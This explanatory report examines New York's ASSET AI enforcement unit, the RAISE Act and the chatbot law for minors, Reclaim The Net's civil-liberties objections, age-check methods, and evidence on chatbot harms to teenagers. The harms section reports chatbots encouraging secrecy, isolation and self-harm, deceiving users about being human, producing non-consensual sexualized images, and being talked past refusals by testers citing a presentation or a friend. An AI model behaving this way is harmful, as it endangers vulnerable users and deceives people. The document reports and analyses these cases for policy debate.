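# Civil-liberties objections to the New York Attorney General's AI safety unit (ASSET)

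## What is the ASSET unit, and which laws will it enforce?

The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit is a team in the New York Attorney General's office set up to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate related harms such as online scams, weak data security and the misuse of personal information. Attorney General Letitia James announced it on 17 November 2026, three weeks after Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law limiting how chatbots may behave toward minors. The state's law on developers of the most powerful AI models takes effect on 1 January 2027.

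The website Reclaim The Net objected to the unit on civil-liberties grounds, arguing that the state's tools include age checks, secret reports and expansive new powers. James set up the unit inside her own office, and no statute governs it specifically. Its powers to make demands of companies and to ask courts for orders come from acts that the legislature passed before the unit existed. If James closed the unit, the law would still require the age checks and the reports, and another part of her office would enforce them.

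### The team and its tasks

Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel for the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), the office is still building her team, so it is too early to know how many cases the unit can handle.

The unit sits within the Economic Justice Division, which polices business conduct. James (2026) wrote in her weekly newsletter of 20 November, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, that the unit will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, which already handles online and data-privacy cases, and lend its expertise to the office's other divisions and bureaus. It could therefore work on cases that have little to do with AI companies. In the same newsletter, James reported a forced-labor lawsuit against the owners and operators of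 a former hotel, the arrest of a real estate broker, and a court order that bars a Syracuse landlord from owning rental units. Nothing suggests that AI played a part in those cases, but they give an idea of which colleagues might ask the unit for help.

StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will enforce AI laws, develop proposals for new ones, and give technical help to investigations elsewhere in the office. James said in the announcement that new technologies "should never come at the expense of New Yorkers' safety and privacy."

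The unit's policy work has a precedent in the chatbot law. Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, developed the bill in close cooperation with James's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The office therefore helped write a law that it will enforce, and the law also lets the attorney general write the detailed regulations. State attorneys general often propose legislation, and this is not irregular, but it is relevant to any complaint about concentrated power because the same office is involved at each stage.

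James's newsletter says the unit will cover data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity, online safety and "other critical issues," so the list is open-ended. Much of this is ordinary consumer protection. FingerLakes1.com reports that the office had already warned New Yorkers about AI-generated celebrity impersonations that promote investment scams, and had encouraged industry employees to report unsafe practices through its whistleblower process. A case against the maker of a fake celebrity endorsement would not require an age check or a confidential safety report.

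### The laws on the list

James's office named seven laws in connection with the unit. They vary widely in age and subject, and only some are specifically about AI.

| Law | What it requires or forbids | Start |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (General Business Law Article 44-B) | Developers of the most powerful AI models must disclose their safety measures and report serious safety incidents to the state | 1 January 2027 |
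| Chatbot law (S9051B/A10379C, Article 48) | Companies may not offer twelve categories of "unsafe" chatbot feature to minors, or to users whose age they have not checked | 1 January 2027 in the printed bill; June 2027 in coverage of the announcement |
| AI companion law (Article 47) | Companies that run companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | 5 November 2025 |
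| SHIELD Act | Businesses that hold New Yorkers' private data must take reasonable steps to protect it and must notify people of breaches | Already in force (enacted 2019) |
| Deceptive-practices law | Businesses may not deceive the public or, since a recent amendment, treat it unfairly or abusively | Already in force (amendment since February 2026) |
| Intimate-images law | People may not distribute intimate images of others in harmful ways, including images made or altered with AI | Already in force |
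| Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act | Advertisers must disclose their use of AI-generated performers in place of human ones | Already in force (since June 2026) |

StateScoop reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce the other six laws. FingerLakes1.com describes the chatbot law as one of the laws "the office can use" against AI harms, which suggests that other bureaus will keep bringing cases under the older statutes.

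RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education. Very few New Yorkers will deal directly with the act, whose heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers." These are companies that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Senate sponsor's summary, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they must write, publish and follow plans for assessing and reducing their models' risks. The act is concerned with catastrophic risks, and the summary mentions AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

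The two chatbot laws are much closer to daily life, and they are easy to confuse because both use the word "companion." The earlier one, Article 47, was enacted with the state budget for fiscal year 2026, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. It applies to systems that sustain personalized conversations simulating a human relationship, according to Mitrani (*New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). It protects users of any age through disclosure and crisis referral, so it doesn't require finding out who is a child.

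Article 48, the law Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, leaves Article 47 in place and goes further. It restricts the design of the chatbot itself and makes an age check a condition of offering the restricted features to anyone. It also has a wider scope. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text of the bill, defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs." The definition does not require a simulated relationship, and the exemptions, such as those for customer-service bots and internal business tools, are narrow. On its face, the definition covers general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as artificial friends, though no court or regulator has yet ruled on the point.

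The deceptive-practices law probably gives the attorney general the most room to act of any of the older laws. Until recently it covered only deceptive conduct, and state courts had confined the attorney general to acts that were "consumer-oriented" or affected the public at large. The FAIR Business Practices Act removed that constraint and added unfair and abusive conduct. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), only the attorney general may sue over the added categories, while private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception. Other states have already used similar laws against AI companies. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of their consumer-protection laws.

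James did not list two laws that often come up in the same debates. The SAFE for Kids Act (General Business Law Article 45) restricts addictive social media feeds for minors and requires platforms to use age assurance, which means some way of determining whether a user is an adult. The Stop Hiding Hate Act requires large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they moderate content. James's office enforces both laws, and the ASSET unit could presumably advise on either, since part of its job is to help other bureaus. But objections to age checks on social media or to state scrutiny of content moderation concern laws outside the unit's announced portfolio.

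The SAFE for Kids Act applies indirectly. Section 1801 of the chatbot law requires companies to check ages by methods permitted under Article 45 and its regulations, so rules the state wrote for social media feeds will shape how people prove their age to a chatbot.

### Who sues and who collects the reports

A second state office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), administers much of the RAISE Act. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT has opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January 2027, and it will oversee the reporting of safety incidents, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers pay an assessment fee when they register, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs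 Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). DIGIT will also assess the developers and publish a report each year.

A large developer registers with DIGIT, pays the fee and publishes its safety plan. If it discovers a "critical safety incident", it has 72 hours to report it to the state, and DIGIT handles the report. If a company appears to have broken the law, the attorney general can bring a civil action, as GovTech pointed out when Hochul signed the act. From January, the ASSET unit will lead this enforcement work.

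The division of duties between the two offices is not entirely clear. The law firm Alston & Bird lists "addressing enforcement" among the duties of the Department of Financial Services, along with writing rules and setting fees, so DIGIT may do more than keep a register. But the offices' main duties are separate, which matters for the complaint about secret reports. The incident reports go to DIGIT under rules that the legislature wrote, so James could not have made them public by designing her unit differently.

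Under the chatbot law, which has no counterpart to DIGIT, the attorney general must maintain a website for complaints from the public, may write the regulations, and brings the lawsuits. The law gives users no right to sue. It leaves more decisions to her office than the other new law does.

### When the chatbot law starts

For the RAISE Act every account agrees on 1 January 2027. The chatbot law has two competing dates.

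Under Section 3 of the bill, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports on the signing gave the same date, including those by Levy for the Associated Press, Yanes (2026) for Newsday (*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*), and LaCasse for the privacy professionals' association IAPP (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Three weeks later, FingerLakes1.com's report on James's announcement gave the start date as June 2027.

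The June date appeared before the announcement, so a slip in the announcement is unlikely to explain it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), posted on 30 October, mentions a news report that gave the date as 1 June 2027, which the site could not reconcile with the bill. Bot Mutiny also pointed out that the governor's press release promised the restrictions only "in the coming months," which is oddly loose wording for a law with a fixed date nine weeks away.

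A chapter amendment would explain all of this. When a New York governor wants changes to a bill that has already passed, she can sign it on the understanding that the legislature will pass an agreed amendment in its next session. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on 19 December 2025, after reportedly agreeing with legislators on amendments to follow in January, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The timing of the chatbot law also fits. Lawmakers adjourned in the first week of June, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Hochul signed the bill months later, when they could no longer amend it in the ordinary course of the session. The Senate's page for the bill also lists an approval memo, a statement issued on signing in which governors commonly record such deals.

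This is the most likely explanation, but it is still a conjecture. Neither the reports of the signing nor FingerLakes1.com's account of the announcement mentions an amendment, so the conflict between the two dates is unresolved. Legally, the printed date governs until the legislature changes it, and the legislature does not return until January 2027. Article 48 could be legally in force for weeks or months while the office that enforces it has told the public that it starts in June. A lawsuit over conduct during that period seems unlikely, but a cautious company would still prepare for January.

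The start date also affects how many of the regulations James can finish before the law takes effect. Section 3 allows her to start writing them at once. A January start would give her about two months from the signing, and a June start would give her five more. Where no regulations are in effect, companies must follow the short set of age-check requirements in the statute itself.

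## What did Reclaim The Net object to?

Reclaim The Net is a website that publishes news and commentary on online censorship, surveillance and privacy. It campaigns against age verification and digital ID, asks its readers for financial support, and openly opposes New York's chatbot law. That is no reason to dismiss its arguments, but the site is a reliable source only for its own opinions. The statutes set out what the laws require.

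Reclaim The Net published three articles on New York's AI laws in November 2026. It made much of its case in the two that appeared before James announced the ASSET unit on 17 November.

### The three articles

Cindy Harper's article of 9 November was about the chatbot law, which Hochul had signed twelve days earlier. The law requires companies to check ages before they offer certain features. The conclusion that adults will lose privacy or anonymity as a result is an inference, and the extent of any loss depends on the methods companies use.

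The bill's definitions help explain why it affects adults. In the text published by the New York State Senate, a user counts as a "covered minor" only when the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is a minor. If the law restricted features only for covered minors, a company could avoid the restrictions by never asking anyone's age. The age-check requirement closes that gap, so an adult who declines the check gets the same limited chatbot as a child.

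Dan Frieth's article of 13 November was about registration under the RAISE Act. The likely background to its headline is Hochul's suggestion in September that the state may need a "kill switch" for AI. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, presented the idea as following California's lead and as part of a push to regulate the industry while Congress fails to act. Hochul was talking about what the state might do in future, and registration with DIGIT is much more modest. Registering does not give the state a way to switch off a company's AI, though a reader who confused the two could think it does.

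Frieth's second article, on 23 November, was about the ASSET unit itself. Most of it is a list of legal provisions, and the criticism is in the subtitle, which includes age checks, secret reports and "expansive new powers" among the state's tools. Even if every line is accurate, such a list can work as an argument, because someone who has just read the subtitle will take each provision as evidence for it.

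The subtitle does not specify which powers are expansive or new. It could refer to investigative powers, such as the power to demand documents, or to the attorney general's authority to write regulations under the chatbot law or sue businesses over unfair and abusive conduct. These last two authorities are new and fairly broad, but neither depends on the unit.

The subtitle also describes only part of the unit's work, since the age checks and incident reports come from two of the seven laws that James's office named. Another of the seven is the SHIELD Act, which covers data security. Someone who worries that a chatbot company will leak scans of driver's licenses has reason to want that law enforced.

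### The case as three arguments

The subtitle names three things without explaining what is wrong with them. The arguments below supply the missing premises.

The argument about age checks starts with the premise that a company can't identify minors without also checking adults. It also assumes that every practical check takes something from the adult, such as an identity document, an image of their face, or a phone number that ties the account to a person. Finally, it assumes that this loss matters, which is plausible for chatbots because people tell them things they would not want attached to their names. The conclusion is that the law protects children by reducing adults' privacy and anonymity.

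The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, made a case similar to Reclaim The Net's in September 2024, when the attorney general's office asked for comments on the SAFE for Kids Act. EFF argued that none of the methods the office had listed was both entirely accurate and protective of privacy. It placed the methods on a spectrum from "dangerous in one way" to "dangerous in a different way," and rejected the idea that some are simply safer than others.

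EFF went beyond the privacy complaint, saying that age-check mandates burden adults' right to reach lawful speech online and that better technology will not remove this burden. The attorney general could reduce the exposure of personal data by approving methods that collect less of it, but only a change to the law or a court ruling could remove the requirement that adults prove their age at all.

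EFF was writing about social media feeds, two years before Hochul signed the chatbot law. Its criticism of the methods still applies because the chatbot law takes its permitted methods from the SAFE for Kids Act. Its point about access to speech applies less directly, since an adult who refuses a check can still use a chatbot if the company offers a version without the restricted features. How much that adult loses depends on how much of the chatbot's ordinary usefulness falls within the twelve categories.

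Reclaim The Net's complaint about secret reports concerns the incident reports that the RAISE Act requires, which the public does not automatically see. The state therefore knows things about dangerous AI systems that the people exposed to them do not. This is an objection to the law only if that imbalance does harm, for instance because outsiders can't judge whether officials responded well to a report without seeing it.

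This objection is stronger when the RAISE Act is compared with a law that would publish every incident report than with having no reporting law. Without a reporting law, companies could keep incidents to themselves, so it's harder to see what the public has lost. Critics of age checks want the state to require less of companies, while the natural remedy for secret reports is to require more disclosure, so someone could reasonably accept either complaint and reject the other.

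Reclaim The Net argued that the powers let an official decide what software may say. This argument rests on the wording of the chatbot law, which defines many of the unsafe features by the chatbot's output. One category covers outputs that encourage users to keep their conversations secret, isolate themselves, or avoid seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults. Another covers outputs that facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. A third covers outputs that put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

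These phrases are open to interpretation. If a teenager complains about her friends and the chatbot suggests a quiet weekend alone, that could be encouragement to self-isolate or sensible advice. The attorney general can settle such questions by regulation and then accuse a company of breaking the rule as she interprets it.

The broad claim that "an official decides what software may say" overstates the attorney general's role. The legislature wrote the twelve categories, and a judge can reject her reading of them. The restrictions also do not apply to users the company has confirmed to be adults. A more defensible objection is that she has considerable influence over borderline cases, and that companies may cut back on lawful and harmless replies to avoid a dispute with her. This objection also makes the age checks more important, because adults have to pass one to avoid the speech limits.

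### Objections to the laws and objections to the unit

Nearly all of these objections are to the laws, and they could be addressed without closing the ASSET unit. The legislature could repeal the age checks or make the incident reports public, and a court could strike down an unconstitutional provision. James could ease some of the burden through the regulations she writes.

The unit still matters to critics of the laws, because a law that nobody enforces puts little pressure on companies and a specialist team makes lawsuits more likely. The unit will also draft proposals for new legislation, so critics who expect those proposals to include more age checks have some reason to oppose it now.

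An objection to the unit itself would have to be about how it works, and would apply even if every law on its list were a good one. For example, one could ask whether the people who propose a law should also enforce it, or what happens to information from one of the unit's investigations when it helps another bureau with a different one.

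## Which harms is the state trying to prevent, and how strong is the evidence?

Whether New Yorkers should accept the burdens that critics object to depends on what the laws would prevent. James's office has given the ASSET unit several harms to work on, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Investment fraud and sexualized images are fairly easy to establish. The harm that chatbots may do to children, which is the reason for the age checks, is much harder to measure.

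### Scams and sexualized images

James learned of the fake celebrity endorsements she has warned about after New Yorkers complained, according to Newsday's *New York Attorney General Letitia James warns of online AI video investment*. They included videos of business leaders such as Elon Musk and Warren Buffett. One of her alerts, published in the Yonkers Times as *Attorney General James Warns New Yorkers of Investment Scams on Meta Platforms*, describes scammers who draw people into investment groups and persuade them to buy cryptocurrencies or cheap stocks. In April 2026 the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New York and New Hampshire were warning of a surge in such scams, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Social Media Investment Scams in the US* (2026).

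James warned that the fake-video schemes could draw in billions of dollars, but that figure is a possible total, not a measured loss. Still, the harm is easy to understand, since victims believe a fake endorsement and send money.

With sexualized images, too, the image itself is the harm. In January 2026 James led a bipartisan group of attorneys general from more than thirty states and territories in writing to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of women and children without consent. Hoodline's *New York Attorney General Letitia James Spearheads Charge Against xAI* (2026) reports that the group demanded that xAI make Grok incapable of producing such images, suspend the users who had made them, and let people block Grok from editing their pictures. The group also worried that xAI would keep the capability as a paid feature. James acknowledged that xAI claimed to have made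 changes, but said it had to do more.

The chatbot law would do little about this problem because its restriction on sexually explicit outputs protects the chatbot's user, while the victim is the person in the picture, who may never have used the chatbot. Once xAI had confirmed that a user was an adult, Article 48 would no longer restrict what Grok made for that user, and the state would have to rely on its intimate-images law and criminal law.

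### The deaths and the lawsuits

Supporters of the chatbot law mainly cite the deaths of teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. Yanes reported that Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been prevented" when she signed the bill.

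Raine died by suicide in 2025, aged 16. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that his interactions with ChatGPT caused his death. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) states as fact that the chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note for him. Its source is a foundation named after him, so it is safer to treat this as the family's account. ChatGPT's role in his death is disputed in the lawsuit.

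The other well-known case is Sewell Setzer's. He was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Florida that October. Zuromski and colleagues write that the chatbot discussed suicide with him at length without encouraging him to speak to his family or a professional.

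Garcia's case ended in January 2026 without a trial. Character.AI, its two founders and Google settled her case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was at first only "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the terms or reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The settlement left open whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, and it is not much evidence either way because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

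State governments have since joined the families. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, but New York did not. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so concern about chatbots is not confined to Democratic states like New York. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

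OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual content, and the Associated Press pointed out that all of the states' allegations might predate it. That timing would not excuse earlier conduct, but it matters in deciding whether a new law is needed. Common Sense Media, which helped develop New York's bill, said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it has a safe product for teenagers.

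These lawsuits can also serve as an argument against the chatbot law, because the eight states sued under ordinary consumer-protection statutes. Nearly every state also brought claims against Meta without needing a chatbot law, and Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in August 2026 as part of an $18 billion settlement. The reply is that a design rule applies before a child is hurt, while litigation is slow. Dozens of attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, about three years before it agreed to the changes.

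James first tried persuasion. In December 2025 she and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking for safeguards to protect children and vulnerable people, according to MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025). They cited the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who died after a fall in March 2025. A Meta chatbot had allegedly convinced him that it was a real woman and invited him to a made-up address in New York City, the Morristown Minute reported. Under Article 48, a chatbot could still claim to be human to someone like him once he had passed an age check, so he would have to rely on the disclosure rule in the earlier companion law.

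### What researchers have found about minors

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 21% used one a few times a week, according to GovTech. A third said they used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, a broad category that includes practicing conversation. The group's chief executive, James Steyer, said in support of the bill that "three in four teens use AI companions." That makes regular use sound more common than the survey found, because the 72% includes teenagers who tried one only once.

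The research organization RAND asked a narrower question and found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, Yanes reported. A bad reply could do the most damage in these conversations.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 47.1% reported at least one harm related to a chatbot. In the survey, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported more of this than older ones. The survey relies on teenagers' memories and their interpretation of what the chatbot meant, so the true rates could be quite different.

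Researchers can avoid that problem by posing as teenagers and recording the answers. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a small pilot of this kind, in which 10 bots each received six harmful proposals from fictional troubled teenagers. The two companion bots endorsed an average of 3.5 of the six proposals (58%), and the eight bots in the role of therapist endorsed an average of 1.5 (25%). In total, the bots gave 19 endorsements in 60 attempts, and no bot effectively opposed all six proposals.

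All ten bots reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity." Nagata and colleagues cite another result from what appears to be the same experiment, that 90% of the bots, which would be nine of the ten, supported a depressed teenager's plan to isolate herself and talk only to AI companions.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested a chatbot using the profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. Zuromski and colleagues report that the chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including a suicide plan. When it refused, the testers often got an answer by saying the question was for a presentation or a friend. A typical child is less determined than these testers, but could easily think of the same excuse.

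Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the counseling service Crisis Text Line, reviewed this literature in August 2026. They found that newer chatbots handle direct statements about suicide much better than older ones did. These chatbots do worse when the user hints at suicidal thoughts or reveals them gradually, which is how teenagers often talk. Companion chatbots tend to do worse than general-purpose ones and offer fewer referrals to help.

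While the studies above examined dangerous replies, *I am here for you* (2025) tested the friendly manner that many of the banned features share. It compared a "relational" style, which used humanlike and affectionate language, to a "transparent" style, in which the chatbot stressed that it was not human. Adolescents trusted the relational style more and felt closer to it, but found the two about equally helpful. Those who preferred the relational style tended to report more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and friends.

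This evidence helps the law's supporters because it suggests that a chatbot can stop pretending to be a friend without seeming less helpful. But the experiment measured trust and closeness, and did not follow the adolescents to find out whether feeling close to a chatbot harmed them.

### What the studies cannot show about cause

No study has followed young chatbot users over time to measure how chatbots affect their risk of suicide, according to Zuromski and colleagues. Tests with fictional teenagers show what a chatbot will write, but a real teenager might ignore it. Most of those tests also used single messages that researchers wrote, while real conversations can last months.

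Surveys have a different weakness. If unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek out chatbots, heavy users will be unhappier on average even if the chatbots do nothing to them. There is some evidence that this happens. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later declines in mental health. They conclude that chatbots may amplify existing problems, but that the evidence doesn't indicate that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behavior.

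Some users also report benefits. In a study of students who used an AI companion, 3% said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. The students were all adults and their answers were self-reported, but teenagers' reports of harm are self-reported too, and it would be inconsistent to count only those.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the feature. Long-term studies aren't needed to justify stopping a product from giving a suicide plan to a 13-year-old, because the reply has no plausible benefit and could lead to a death. A ban on friendliness needs better evidence, since some lonely teenagers may get comfort from it and most will probably come to no harm.

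### Why the sponsors regulated design

Before this bill, laws usually required disclosures and crisis procedures, as New York's own Article 47 does. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial in a medical journal, criticizes California's similar law, arguing that a distressed teenager's safety late at night depends on how the chatbot behaves, and that a company's reminders and policy documents can't guarantee this. Research on crisis referrals provides some support for that view. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one.

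In its fact sheet on the bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, Common Sense Media argues more broadly that constant availability and validation create an artificial intimacy, which can displace a child's real relationships. It says the bill covers general-purpose chatbots because a child may start with homework and move on to personal problems, by which time the chatbot seems like a trusted friend. If that's right, a law that covered only products sold as companions would miss many of the conversations that worry the bill's supporters.

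The fact sheet describes the bill as "written in partnership with" James, and Steyer and James co-wrote a newspaper article supporting it. It isn't clear who drafted which clause. Common Sense Media also ran the main usage survey and some of the chatbot tests, so the same group supplied much of the evidence, helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. Its figures may well be sound, but independent studies should count for more.

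Gonzalez introduced the bill on 27 January 2026, and both houses had passed it unanimously by 5 June. The sponsors changed it a good deal in between. The January version, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from using "I" or "me" with minors. It restricted flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, whereas the final law restricts flattery in general. It also listed encouragement of "substantial physical harm to others," which the final list omits, oddly, given that the eight states accuse ChatGPT of helping people plan attacks.

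The January version also let injured people sue. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself and he did, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. This would have helped families because research can't yet establish that chatbots contribute to such injuries. The final law drops both the right to sue and the presumption.

The Business Council of New York State still objected in May, arguing that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government.

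### How well the evidence fits the twelve categories

The evidence is strongest for the categories that concern dangerous content, and gets weaker the more a category concerns the chatbot's manner. The table groups the twelve categories in the final text from the New York State Senate by the evidence behind them.

| What the law withholds | Most relevant evidence | Support for the restriction |
|---|---|---|
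| Encouraging suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Tests with fictional teenagers; teenagers' own reports | Strong for suicide and self-harm, thinner for eating and drugs |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | Bots that endorsed a depressed teenager's plan to isolate herself | Fairly strong, from small tests |
| Sexually explicit content | Common Sense Media's finding that chatbots produce it easily | Strong that it occurs; the case for withholding it from children hardly depends on research |
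| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Worse results from companion bots | Moderate; the reason for those results is an inference |
| Seeming human, claiming a relationship, deceiving minors about being a machine, or otherwise simulating companionship (four categories) | The experiment on relational style | Indirect: it found more trust and closeness, not harm |
| Flattery | Experiments in which flattering AI made people surer they were right | Indirect, and not specific to minors |
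| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | No direct test of opinions | Weak |
| Unprompted questions about emotions | No direct test | Weak |
| Using personal information from earlier sessions, or from more than twelve hours before | No direct test | Weak, and possibly counterproductive |

The case for restricting opinions depends on a long chain of inferences. A chatbot that says which of two novels it prefers may seem a little more like a person, which may make a teenager feel closer to it, and that closeness may lead some teenagers to rely on it too much. The relational-style experiment supports part of this chain, but it tested a whole manner of speaking, so it can't show that opinions matter on their own.

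The restriction on memory has a more serious problem. Supporters can reasonably argue that a chatbot that remembers a child's troubles will feel more like a friend. But teenagers often reveal suicidal thoughts over several sessions, and Zuromski and colleagues suggest that chatbots may need to track warning signs across a user's conversation history. Article 48 would stop a chatbot from using what a 15-year-old said about her mental health last week, even to recognize that she is getting worse. The statute has no exception for this, and it is unclear whether James could create one by regulation.

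## What would age checks mean for people who use chatbots?

Under Article 48, adults will have to prove their age before using a chatbot that gives opinions, talks like a person or remembers personal problems they mentioned in earlier conversations.

### How section 1801 sorts users

Section 1801 bars a company from providing unsafe AI companion features to a user in New York unless the company has used a permitted age-assurance method to check whether the user is a minor and does not actually know that the user is one. The table shows how both conditions apply to four users.

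| User | Does the company know that the user is a minor? | Has the user passed a permitted check? | Restricted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who passes a check | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Adult who has not taken a check | No | No | Barred |
| Minor whose age the company knows | Yes | No | Barred |
| Minor who wrongly passes as an adult | No | Yes | Allowed until the company learns the truth |

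An adult who skips the age check can still ask the chatbot to explain a lease, correct her Spanish or write code, because the law restricts particular features, not access to the product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a privacy group, wrote that the SAFE for Kids Act similarly does not force companies to make age determination a condition of using their platforms, unlike many state age-check laws.

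But Article 48 does not require a company to offer her the restricted version. The SAFE for Kids rules forbid a platform from shutting out a minor because a parent has refused consent, and Article 48 has no similar clause. A chatbot company could avoid the cost of maintaining two versions by checking everyone who signs up, or by removing the features for all its New York users and checking nobody. The number of adults who face a check therefore depends heavily on which option companies find cheapest.

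Article 48's restrictions apply to any minor whose age the company knows, even if a parent consents to lifting them. A 17-year-old with willing parents therefore gets the same limits as an eight-year-old. The SAFE for Kids Act, by contrast, lets a parent consent to an addictive feed.

If a permitted check wrongly passes a 15-year-old, the company has not broken the law, because it used a proper method and did not know her age. That could change if she later tells the chatbot that she is starting tenth grade. The statute leaves unclear whether a company "actually knows" something that only its software has processed. This could matter a lot for chatbots, because users tell them about their lives.

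New York's Article 48 requires a company to treat a user as a minor if it has no indication of the user's age. Most laws on companion chatbots protect minors only where the company "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is one, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council of New York State complained that the age-check mandate contradicted the bill's "actual knowledge" standard. The final text still has a version of this problem. It defines a "covered minor" as someone the company knows to be a minor. Under a literal reading, a company that must determine that a user is "not a covered minor" would only have to check what it already knows. The sensible reading is that the company must find out whether the user is an adult, and section 1804 supports this by referring to the user's "minor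 or adult status."

The law also requires companies to know roughly where their users are. In the text published by the New York State Senate, conduct falls wholly outside the state if the user is physically outside it. New York's law therefore allows a Buffalo resident on holiday in Ohio to use every feature without an age check.

### Which checks count

The permitted methods are those in the SAFE for Kids rules. James's office released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. They set performance standards and let companies choose the technology.

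*New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the three types of age check that the rules allow. Age estimation uses a physical or behavioral trait and might involve a selfie, short video or voice recording. Age inference works out a person's age from other verified information, such as the history of an email address or phone number. Age verification relies on identification or an official record.

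Email checks are the least familiar of these. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, quotes Andy Lulham of Verifymy, a company that sells them. Lulham said that the check looks at where people have used an address before and doesn't involve reading their emails. For instance, it can compare the address with records from mortgage providers, credit card companies and utilities. An address given to a mortgage lender probably belongs to an adult.

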